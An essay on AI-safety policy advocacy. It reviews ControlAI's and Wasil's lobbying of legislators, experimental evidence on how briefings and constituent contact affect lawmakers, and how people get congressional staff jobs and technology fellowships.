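Britain requires much less disclosure. Its statutory register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client, but not an organisation's own staff who lobby for it. MPs do not have to publish their meetings with advocates. Charities may campaign for a change in the law if it serves their charitable purpose, but they must stay out of party politics.

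### Wasil's two months in Congress

Wasil had little policy experience before joining the Center for AI Safety's governance work in March 2023. While helping with the consultation response, Wasil wondered how officials would react to its ideas, and asked between 10 and 20 people in AI governance whether to go and find out. Most people in the field had never spoken to a congressional aide. Several of those Wasil asked encouraged the plan, but one prominent figure asked Wasil not to go, presumably fearing that a clumsy newcomer would damage the cause. The trip was Wasil's own idea, and the center approved it.

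In May and June 2023, Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, mostly legislative assistants and the more junior legislative correspondents. Few dismissed extinction as science fiction, though Wasil had expected them to. Many said they were worried and glad that someone else was working on it, but they did not intend to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a major part in someone else's.

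A few aides sent Wasil drafts their offices were working on, and a few introduced Wasil to their bosses, two members in all. About four aides cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance. Wasil thinks most of the trip's value came from finding these aides and starting to get to know them.

That is one strong ally for every 12 to 18 meetings. The two months' work could prove very worthwhile if one of the four later helps write an important law, but Wasil does not report that any bill changed. Wasil also emailed technology aides in general rather than focusing on the committees that would handle an AI bill, and the offices most willing to meet a stranger may not be the most powerful.

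The timing was also unusually good. ChatGPT was about six months old, offices had not settled on a position, and aides badly wanted someone to explain the basics. Wasil doubts that any other subject would have produced so many meetings. In a later note, Wasil says that officials now need an explanation of specific dangers, draft language, and a case that starts from American interests rather than humanity's, and that they no longer need to be told AI matters for national security.

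### ControlAI's campaign in Britain and abroad

ControlAI began with no contacts in the British Parliament. García Martínez started briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, usually with a colleague, and had held more than 150 meetings by February 2026. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* classes 140 of these as introductory briefings. In 126 of them ControlAI spoke to parliamentarians directly, and in the other 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. British legislators are easier to reach partly because they have few staff. An MP typically has three to five, and some members of the Lords have none.

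ControlAI asked each parliamentarian it briefed to support a short public statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on Britain to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. By May 2025, about one in three of those briefed had agreed. The first supporters were the hardest to recruit. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues to ControlAI, and the total had passed 100 by February 2026.

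The fullest assessment of these results, published in 2026, is not independent. Its authors, lgonza and a co-writer, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose these ties and give enough detail that readers can check some of their conclusions.

lgonza and a co-writer report that 125 politicians supported ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees over the period, about three of whom worked on British parliamentary advocacy. Around 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. That rate would give fewer than 80 signatures from the 160 or so meetings ControlAI had held by then, so more than a third of the supporters probably signed some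 other way, for instance by email. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's tools, but lgonza and the co-writer attribute only five to ten signatures to those emails.

They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians faster than almost any of eight other British campaigns, at about 94 a year, or 31 per staff member doing the work. This conclusion depends on some generous choices. They count from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would reduce the rate to about 75 a year. They also compare ControlAI's mixture of MPs, peers and devolved legislators with the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on Europe that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI won roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. That is well below the People's Pledge and the same rate as Zero Hour, a climate campaign with one or two parliamentary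 staff. Matching Zero Hour on a subject as new and strange as superintelligence is still impressive.

It is harder to establish how much of this support ControlAI caused. lgonza and the co-writer acknowledge that some supporters might have reached the same view without a briefing, because AI was constantly in the news. García Martínez agrees that outside events helped, especially the spread of sexualised deepfakes. The assessment still considers ControlAI the main cause, because it found no similar group of legislators in any other country. That is a reasonable argument that ControlAI had some effect on who spoke out, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the method and how much from the skill of the people using it.

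Signatures have since led to action in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that gives backbench MPs a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

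ControlAI has taken the method abroad with very few people. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), said in March 2026 that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, plus more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada and Germany, where it had one staff member each, the number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. In Canada, ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and its staff have testified before four parliamentary committees. More than 30 Canadian legislators now support a call for an international ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. That is about a quarter of the number ControlAI briefed, but endorsing a ban is a bigger step than endorsing the regulation in the British statement.

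The American results look more like Wasil's. In about nine months, ControlAI, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, met 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices, so most offices sent an aide. ControlAI also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group shared a draft bill with offices of both parties, but the best-known bill in Congress belongs to Sanders, an independent on the left, and Casar, a Democrat. ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on theirs. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, used that connection to claim that the American bill came from London and was paid for by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. An outside group can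 be nonpartisan and still become identified with the politicians who take up its proposal.

### How plainly to speak about extinction

People who work on AI policy have long disagreed about whether to tell officials at once that AI could cause human extinction, or to begin with risks officials already accept, such as cyberattacks, and raise extinction later or not at all. The best evidence in this dispute comes from ControlAI, which showed its statement to a number of MPs and staffers. They all warned that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed.

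Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, agrees with ControlAI. He describes a coalition of about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, preparing a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, because its drafters wanted to gain access to officials and feared that they would stop reading if it did. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. Segerie objects that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Starting with a milder risk doesn't reliably lead officials to consider more serious ones either. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in 2026, the officials Segerie met became interested in cybersecurity but not in other risks.

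How people speak may matter as well as what they say. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, and that they are more likely to treat extinction as a serious possibility if the speaker does.

People who take the gradual approach do so partly because an aide new to the problem may need several steps of explanation before the conclusion sounds sane. An office can also support incident reporting or stronger security without believing that AI could kill everyone. Advisers also worry about losing access. Wasil thinks some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct, and Segerie concedes that CeSIA gets into some diplomatic and technical meetings because it looks like a serious institution. Segerie also accepts that a first meeting doesn't always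 have to be blunt if a useful measure can pass without bluntness.

In 2023, Wasil took a middle approach, listing loss of control among other dangers without dwelling on it. Looking back, Wasil would have emphasised it more. That view is useful evidence because Wasil had seen dozens of aides react, but it is still one person's judgement, and nobody knows how the same aides would have responded to a blunter pitch.

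ControlAI's experience also lacks a comparison. It shows that the advice against using the word "extinction" was wrong, but ControlAI did not try a milder statement on a similar group, so it is unclear whether one would have won more signatures or fewer. Its approach was also less blunt than it sounds. The statement attributes the extinction warning to famous scientists and company heads, so signatories don't have to make the claim themselves, and it asked only for regulation that the government had already promised. ControlAI turned to a ban later, once parliamentarians knew the subject. García Martínez recommends the same order in a briefing, first showing the legislator who has signed the warning and then explaining why the signatories are worried.

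In Congress the two approaches have moved closer together, because officials are beginning to accept loss of control as a real risk. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that after AI systems broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026, politicians on both sides put forward proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. An adviser can now start with an incident the aide has read about and get to extinction risk within the same half hour.

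For most advisers, the best course is probably to do that, crediting the warning to the experts who gave it and making a request the office can act on this year. Leaving extinction out altogether is risky because many people in this field have published their views, and an aide deciding whether to trust a new contact can find them in a minute.

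## Does contact with legislators change what they do?

Wasil and ControlAI know whom they met and who signed afterwards, but not what those offices would have done if nobody had contacted them. An office that accepts a meeting about AI may already have been worried about it. Randomised trials avoid this problem. If researchers choose at random which offices an advocate contacts, the contacted and uncontacted offices should be alike in other respects, and a later difference too large to be chance must come from the contact. The trials so far have dealt with subjects like child welfare, veterans' benefits and school bullying, so applying their results to AI takes some judgement.

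The trial closest to what AI safety groups do took place in Congress in 2019. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and randomly assigned them either to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to a comparison group. In the programme, a team member asked an aide what the office hoped to achieve on child and family policy. The team then found researchers who knew the subject, trained them in how to work with Congress and what the lobbying rules forbid, and set up a meeting. Afterwards the researchers could answer further questions, write fact sheets, testify or comment on draft bills, but nobody in the programme lobbied for a bill. The comparison offices got only publicly available research materials.

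About six months later, aides in the programme rated research 7% more valuable for understanding an issue than aides in the comparison group did. The groups did not differ detectably in how useful they found research for designing a policy or defending a position already taken. Crowley and colleagues also read the 2,029 pieces of legislation the offices introduced in six months. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those referred to research in some way. The share of offices that introduced a child and family bill referring to research was about 23% higher in the programme than in the comparison group, and the share that introduced one without such a reference was 21% lower. The programme did not affect whether an office introduced a child and family bill at all.

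The result for bills is more convincing than the survey, because aides who have had months of free help may feel they should be polite about research. But a bill could count as using research just by calling for a study. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) found in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that congressional offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold, so some of the new wording may have been added to justify decisions already made. All 96 offices had also agreed to take part, so the trial shows how help affects offices that want it. Those are roughly the offices that would answer an AI safety group's emails.

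An advocate who contacts a legislator can hope for a meeting, a change in the legislator's beliefs, a public statement such as co-sponsoring a bill, or a change in the law. Crowley and colleagues measured beliefs and the wording of bills, but didn't report whether any law changed. Other trials have studied each of these four outcomes.

### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment run in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted House members to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed 191 offices, all of one party, to ask for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 offices, which the researchers picked at random, called the supporters "donors", while the otherwise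 identical emails to the other 127 called them "constituents". The researchers recorded the most senior person each office offered for the meeting.

| Most senior person at the meeting | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
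| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The member or chief of staff attended a meeting in eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations and in three of the 127 that did not. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, though the gap for members alone might. The emails did not even say that the donors had given to that member.

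Congressional staff say in surveys that constituents matter most to them, and these supporters all lived near the district offices where they asked to meet. But when their requests didn't mention money, they usually got a legislative assistant or nobody, much as Wasil did. CREDO Action sent each office no more than two emails, to treat them all the same, so a more persistent group would probably have done better.

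Other details of a request can matter too. *Getting a High Heel in the Door* (2020) reports a trial in which female state legislators were twice as likely as their male colleagues to respond to a simple meeting request from a women's group. When the request signalled that constituents were mobilising, the men's response rate doubled.

Access did not visibly help CREDO Action's bill. Nine more members co-sponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman note that nine co-sponsors are too few to show whether access makes a difference. The House never voted on the bill.

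### Changing a belief

The best evidence that research can change a politician's mind comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs when they heard the findings. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests that they were judging the evidence rather than just deferring to academics, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

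American legislators may be less curious, at least about voters. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found in a field experiment that most state legislators were not interested in learning what their constituents thought. Evidence on whether a programme works helps a mayor solve a practical problem, while a poll may give a legislator unwelcome news. An adviser on AI can offer evidence about what works or about what voters think, and policymakers seem more likely to listen to the former.

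No trial has measured whether a meeting makes a legislator more worried about losing control of AI. Becoming more worried about this is a bigger change of mind than accepting that a tax letter works, and it is harder to check.

### Winning a public statement

Political scientist Adam Zelizer tested the effect of briefings in a Southern state legislature in 2015, while working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He described the study to Matt Grossmann in a podcast episode, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills, chose four at random for each of about 75 legislators, and spent about 15 minutes discussing those four with each legislator. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they had discussed with him and 8.1% of those they had not. That is about one extra co-sponsor for every 20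 legislators briefed on a bill or, since each meeting covered four bills, one extra co-sponsorship for about every five meetings.

The briefings also lowered support for one of the 16 bills, which had contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who had discussed it with Zelizer were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had fixed the error by then. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, but the result fits the idea that legislators were paying attention to the contents and not just doing an intern a favor.

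Legislators in that state shared offices, so Zelizer could test whether a briefing also influenced legislators who hadn't attended it. Combining the 2015 trial with a repeat in 2016, he estimated that the effect on an office mate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator he briefed. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer concludes that changing one legislator's mind can change several. Members of Congress have separate offices, so any similar effect there would have to spread through committees, friendships or staff.

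Later trials have been less encouraging, especially for outsiders. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a 2016 trial in the same legislature that compared the veterans' group's staffer with an outside advocate, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators. Both briefed legislators face to face with the same information. Support was 26.7% for bills the staffer covered, 13.5% for bills the advocate covered and 16.3% for bills neither covered.

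But the staffer's briefings had, by chance, covered two popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the staffer's effect at 4.0 points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate's at minus 1.2 (standard error 2.1). Neither effect is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them could easily be chance. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate. That is plausible and would favour working inside government, but this trial is weak evidence for it.

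The same researchers ran three trials with professional lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state and found no clear effect. Each trial covered around 200 legislators, and the lobbyists sent emails asking for a public message on Twitter in support of student aid or building grants. In the first two trials, they emailed every legislator and included a page of research for a random selection. Those who got the research were slightly less likely to post, at 1.4% against 2.9% in the first trial and 2.4% against 3.4% in the second, but these differences were small enough to be chance. In the third trial, the lobbyists emailed about half the legislators and did not contact the rest, and nobody in either group posted.

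Where lobbyists meet legislators may affect how well they persuade them. In California, a lobbying firm invited a third of state legislators to a meeting in the Capitol and a third to a restaurant, and left the rest alone. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, written by the researchers, reports that legislators lobbied over a meal were more than 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy publicly than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points, perhaps because they count everyone the firm invited, not only those it reached. The effect was largest among legislators who already leaned toward the lobbyist's position. One of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, and Washington's gift rules would make the method hard to copy, so it is safest to treat this as evidence that unhurried conversation helps.

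Legislators can also persuade each other. In two further trials by Zelizer, members of a bipartisan group discussed bills he chose at random. According to PoliSciData's *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, those bills won about twice as much support from the group's members as bills they did not discuss, and the effect was about as strong across party lines as within a party.

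Email can work when legislators already want the information. During the first year of the pandemic, a team that included Crowley emailed 3,034 state legislators on health committees up to 75 short research summaries each and sent none to another 1,016. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, found that the first group published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research. Posts with technical terms rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. Each mailing led to an average of two real exchanges between a researcher and an office, such as a meeting or a request to testify. But using the language of research is a much smaller commitment than backing a bill, and few subjects have been as urgent to health committees as COVID-19 was in 2020.

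### Changing a vote or a law

Two trials found that messages from constituents changed votes on a bill. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Writing your representatives* summarises a 2009 study by Daniel Bergan in New Hampshire, in which an average of about three emails raised a legislator's support by 20 percentage points. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, which may help explain the large effect.

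Bergan and Rick Cole then ran a larger experiment in Michigan, published as *Call Your Legislator*. In 2011 a coalition there was pressing for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill and put those who agreed through to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not differ detectably by party or by how competitive the district was.

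Calls from interest groups seem to influence legislators less than calls from constituents. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 trial by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, while there was some evidence that constituents' calls did.

Contact with legislators can change votes without changing the law. The effect has to be large enough to overturn the margin, and the closest votes tend to be on bills that divide the parties, where legislators are least open to persuasion. The House passed its 2027 defence bill by 13 votes, so seven members could have defeated it by switching sides, but a few phone calls would hardly have persuaded them. Legislators are easier to persuade on a popular bill, but it may pass anyway or fail for an unrelated reason. One of Zelizer's veterans' bills would have let military trainees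 keep a college scholarship for longer. Most legislators could comfortably support it, but it died because the state did not want to pay for it.

None of the trials with legislators has shown that contact changed a law. Zelizer detected no effect of his group discussions on the content or passage of bills, but he had far too few bills to expect to detect one. Researchers can detect changes in individual legislators' behaviour in a trial with 100 legislators, but to detect changes in laws they would need many bills, with advocates working on a random selection of them.

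The nearest thing to a success is again in Brazil, where one session for mayors changed what their governments did. None of the American trials found as much. At a national convention, researchers invited a random group of mayors to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, and gave those who came a printed summary. Hjort and colleagues found that informing mayors about the research made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Columbia Business School's *Making academic research accessible* reports a 33% increase among officials who attended the session, measured 15 to 24 months later.

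But a mayor can send letters without a legislative majority, and no industry lobbies against the letters. In Washington, an official who runs an agency's testing programme and can adopt a better method next month is the closest equivalent to a Brazilian mayor, much closer than a junior member of Congress. If the result carries over to AI at all, it supports spending some time on the executive branch.

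### Why a contested AI bill is different

Bergan expects constituents' messages to have less effect on issues that are well known and polarising. Zelizer gives a similar warning about briefings. A legislator who has never heard of a bill may decide based on one page, because they have nothing to weigh against it. On a famous bill, they have hundreds of other pages to consider, as well as the party's position and their own past statements.

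Opponents can also lobby legislators, but nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the veterans' bills in 2016, so the advocate's information went unanswered. If an AI safety group persuades an aide that developers should have to report dangerous failures, a company can send an engineer the next day to explain why the definition of a dangerous failure is unworkable. Kalla and Broockman's trial suggests that the company may also meet someone more senior than an aide if its employees are donors. According to figures Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

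Another reason for caution is that small trials detect only large effects, so those that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Camp and colleagues also mention what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that the many influences on a legislator, including constituents, donors, colleagues, party leaders and the press, cannot all be large, consistent and independent of one another. If three emails routinely moved votes by 20 points, legislators' positions would swing far more than they do.

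Congress is also much busier than a state legislature. *Writing your representatives* cites research showing that a congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so the 22 calls that worked in Michigan would have been about 2% of one week's total. The essay adjusts the state results for the country's population, then halves them because Congress gets more attention. It estimates that a campaign would need about 19,000 messages for a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. This is a reasonable first guess, but nobody has tested whether the effect shrinks in proportion to population, and the effect could vanish.

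These problems affect some AI bills more than others. A ban on superintelligence is well known, and companies have strong reasons to fight it. A reporting programme inside the defence bill is more like a veterans' bill, since few members have a view on it and most would welcome a clear explanation. If Zelizer's first result held in Congress, briefing all 535 offices on such a measure would win it about 27 co-sponsors. That is probably too optimistic, given the weaker result in 2016, but even ten would help a little-known bill.

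The disappointing lobbying trials may also be weak evidence about the kind of help that advisers on AI most want to give, because in all four the advocate arrived after the bills' contents were largely settled. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, on what goes into a draft or which bills a committee takes up. Apart from Crowley and colleagues' count of references to research, no trial has tested this.

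### One meeting or many?

Segerie doubts that a single meeting achieves much. He cites studies of deep canvassing, in which campaigners have personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. By his account, ten minutes of such conversation shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and brief campaign contact has almost no effect on how people vote. If the best known method of persuasion does so little, he argues, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities will do "almost nothing." He thinks officials need to hear the same message several times, from people who do not seem to be working together, so he would like donors to stop treating overlap between AI governance groups as waste.

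Trials with legislators are better evidence about legislators than the doorstep study, and some of them found larger effects. The doorstep effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of a group past about 3% of the others. If willingness to co-sponsor follows a bell curve and everyone above some threshold signs, the rise in the share of bills signed from 8.1% to 13.5% in Zelizer's first trial implies a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly four times the doorstep effect. The 2016 estimate implies a shift of about 0.15. The comparison is loose, since one study measured attitudes and the other signatures, but "almost nothing" is too pessimistic for an easy request on an obscure bill.

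It may be about right for Segerie's aim of convincing officials that AI could kill a large part of humanity. An official who accepts this has to revise their whole worldview and perhaps risk looking foolish. The doorstep studies are a better guide here because the canvassers were also trying to change attitudes that people already held.

The second half of the argument is weaker. Doorstep studies that measure one conversation cannot show that five would work, or that five different speakers would do better than one. The few trials that varied the amount of contact give Segerie little support. In Michigan, 65 calls did no better than 22, although they came from many different people. In Camp and colleagues' Northern state, 2.4% of legislators who received no research in either year posted their support in the second year, compared with 3.2% of those who received it in one year and 1.2% of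 those who received it in both. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that more messages made no difference on prominent issues and were counterproductive on obscure ones.

These results don't refute Segerie either. The smallest group in Michigan had a target of 22 calls, so the trial cannot show whether one would have been enough, and the calls plainly came from a single campaign. The Northern lobbyist sent the same kind of page about the same two programmes a year apart. Segerie is describing a scientist, a security official and a constituent who each raise the problem unprompted, and nobody has tested that. A trial could do so by having one organisation brief some offices three times and three organisations brief others once each.

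The congressional trial by Crowley and colleagues involved continuing contact and produced results. But the offices also got a needs assessment, well-matched experts and help with drafting, so there is no way to tell how much the repeated contact contributed.

Research on how legislators influence each other supports the part of Segerie's argument about who delivers the message. Besides Zelizer's findings on office mates, the evidence includes a study of Congress that Christian Fong conducted and described to Grossmann. Fong looked at members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else in Congress was changing. Colleagues who had often co-sponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed 73% of the time, so this removed a fair share of the remaining disagreement. ControlAI's supporters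 in Parliament also brought in colleagues. Once an AI safety group has convinced one member of the right committee, that member is probably its best next messenger.

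## How do people get to work in Congress?

Congressional aides write the bills, so some people who worry about AI would rather become aides than give briefings. Most congressional careers start with an internship or a front-desk job, and it usually takes two to five years to get from there to a job that is mainly about policy. People with experience in another field can sometimes skip those years, and several fellowships help them do it.

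### The ordinary ladder

More than half of full-time congressional staff were once interns. In a member's personal office, interns answer phones, show constituents around the Capitol and take notes at hearings. The first permanent job is usually as a staff assistant, who runs the front desk and often manages the interns, or as a legislative correspondent, who writes letters explaining the member's positions to voters. Going from staff assistant to legislative assistant takes about two or three years in the House and three to five in the Senate, though luck makes a big difference.

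Legislative assistants can rise to legislative director or move to a committee, often when the member they work for gets a senior position on it. Few people start on a committee, because committees have hardly any entry-level jobs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) gives median pay for these jobs in the House, and its companion report covers the Senate. Both use 2026 dollars.

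| Post in a personal office | House, 2025 | Senate, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $61,600 | $58,200 |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,900 | $68,600 |
| Legislative assistant | $80,100 | $93,100 |
| Legislative director | $122,700 | $176,800 |
| Chief of staff | $190,000 | $227,900 |

House committees pay their staff more than House members pay theirs. The median "professional staff member", roughly the committee equivalent of a legislative assistant, earned about $129,500 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

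A newcomer can expect to earn less than these medians, which include bonuses and cover only people who held the same job in the same office for a whole year. The minimum salary in the House is $45,000. Anne Meeker, a former aide who now helps run the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, says in Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026) that this is a "tough sell" in Washington, especially for people supporting children or parents. Still, pay at the bottom has improved. After inflation, the median House staff assistant earned 34% more in 2025 than in 2016, while the median legislative director earned only 4% more.

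Entry-level jobs in the House have become scarcer. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* uses House payroll records to show that the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides fell 16%, from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Offices increasingly rely on interns, and had more than 5,750 in 2025. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it. Many of the others never wanted a career there, so a determined intern's chances are better than 13%, but there are far more interns than entry-level jobs.

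People who get in can rise quickly because their colleagues keep leaving. LegiStorm, which sells data on congressional staff, calculates a turnover index on which higher numbers mean more departures. For 2025, the index was 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate, which helps explain why House staff are promoted sooner.

### How offices choose people

The House has a résumé bank and emails a weekly list of vacancies to anyone who subscribes, as Villanova University's *Launching Your Career in the Legislative Branch* explains. But offices fill many jobs without advertising them. When they do advertise, they get so many applications that candidates rarely get an interview without a recommendation from someone the hiring manager knows. Job seekers therefore spend dozens of hours meeting current and former aides for coffee or calling them briefly, and ask each one who else they should meet.

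Most offices like to hire people from the member's own state or district, so it makes sense for applicants to start with the members who represent their home area. Grades and degree subjects matter little. Permanent residents can hold most congressional jobs, while federal agencies nearly always want citizens. Most congressional jobs don't require a security clearance.

Applicants should consider party before home state when choosing an office, because switching parties later is very hard. Even an internship gives people their first references and contacts, most of them in one party. An aide also has to work on the party's whole programme, and will be miserable if they think most of it is wrong.

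Applicants who insist on an AI job may never get started. Taking on a new subject inside an office is much easier than getting hired there. An assistant who covers tax can help the colleague who covers technology, and is the obvious replacement when that colleague leaves. Starting with another subject is good advice for someone who has ten years, but less so for someone who expects transformative AI in three.

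### Campaigns and mid-career moves

Campaign work is a less predictable way to get a job in Congress. Most junior aides who never interned either worked on their member's campaign or had a personal connection to the member. If the candidate loses, the campaign worker has some new contacts in the party but no job.

People with several years' experience elsewhere can join as legislative assistants or committee staff. They tend to come from think tanks or policy jobs in industry, where they may already have briefed congressional aides, and many have a graduate degree. LegiStorm counted 125 lobbyists who moved into Congress in 2025. More senior jobs, such as legislative director, almost never go to people who haven't worked in Congress, because the work depends on knowing its procedures and politics. Committees occasionally make an exception for an expert from a federal agency.

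Sheeva Azma began a neuroscience PhD in Washington in 2008, hoping to win a congressional fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The fellowship required a doctorate, which Azma never finished, but Azma still worked in Congress twice, according to *A Scientist's Guide to Staff Roles in the US Congress* (Azma, 2024).

### Fellowships

A fellowship lets someone with technical knowledge start at about the level of a legislative assistant. An outside organisation selects and pays the fellow and helps them find a congressional office, which then directs their work. Some critics object to outsiders paying people who work for Congress, but offices like the arrangement because a fellow costs them nothing. At one time the average TechCongress fellow received offers from more than seven offices.

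The Horizon Fellowship covers AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces its call for applications to the 2027 cohort. Applicants had to answer written questions by 30 August 2026. The remaining steps were interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

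From January to March 2027 the new fellows will train remotely while keeping their current jobs. They will learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on emerging technology. In April and May they will look for an office to host them. The fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon says nearly every fellow finds a place and most get more than one offer. They usually start in the summer and stay for a year, and may be able to stay for a second.

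Horizon pays fellows a base salary of $130,000. They typically have a PhD or at least three years of relevant experience. Senior fellows, with 12 years or more, get at least $190,000. Junior fellows get $78,000 but can go only to think tanks, so Horizon doesn't offer recent graduates a direct way into Congress. The $130,000 base salary is more than the median House legislative director earns. A fellow on that salary who stayed in Congress as a legislative assistant at the median House salary would take a pay cut of about $50,000, which must put some people off.

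TechCongress places fellows only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years as an aide to a House Democrat, a job in which technology questions kept coming up and experts were hard to find. It has placed 140 people, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, and its 16 fellows for 2026 went to offices of both parties.

Fellows may not work on the subject they came for. Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She worked on a bill to expand broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander was already briefing congressional staff for a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), but felt odd recommending policy without having worked in Congress. He spent his TechCongress year with the Senate Small Business Committee,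 helping to draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research by small firms.

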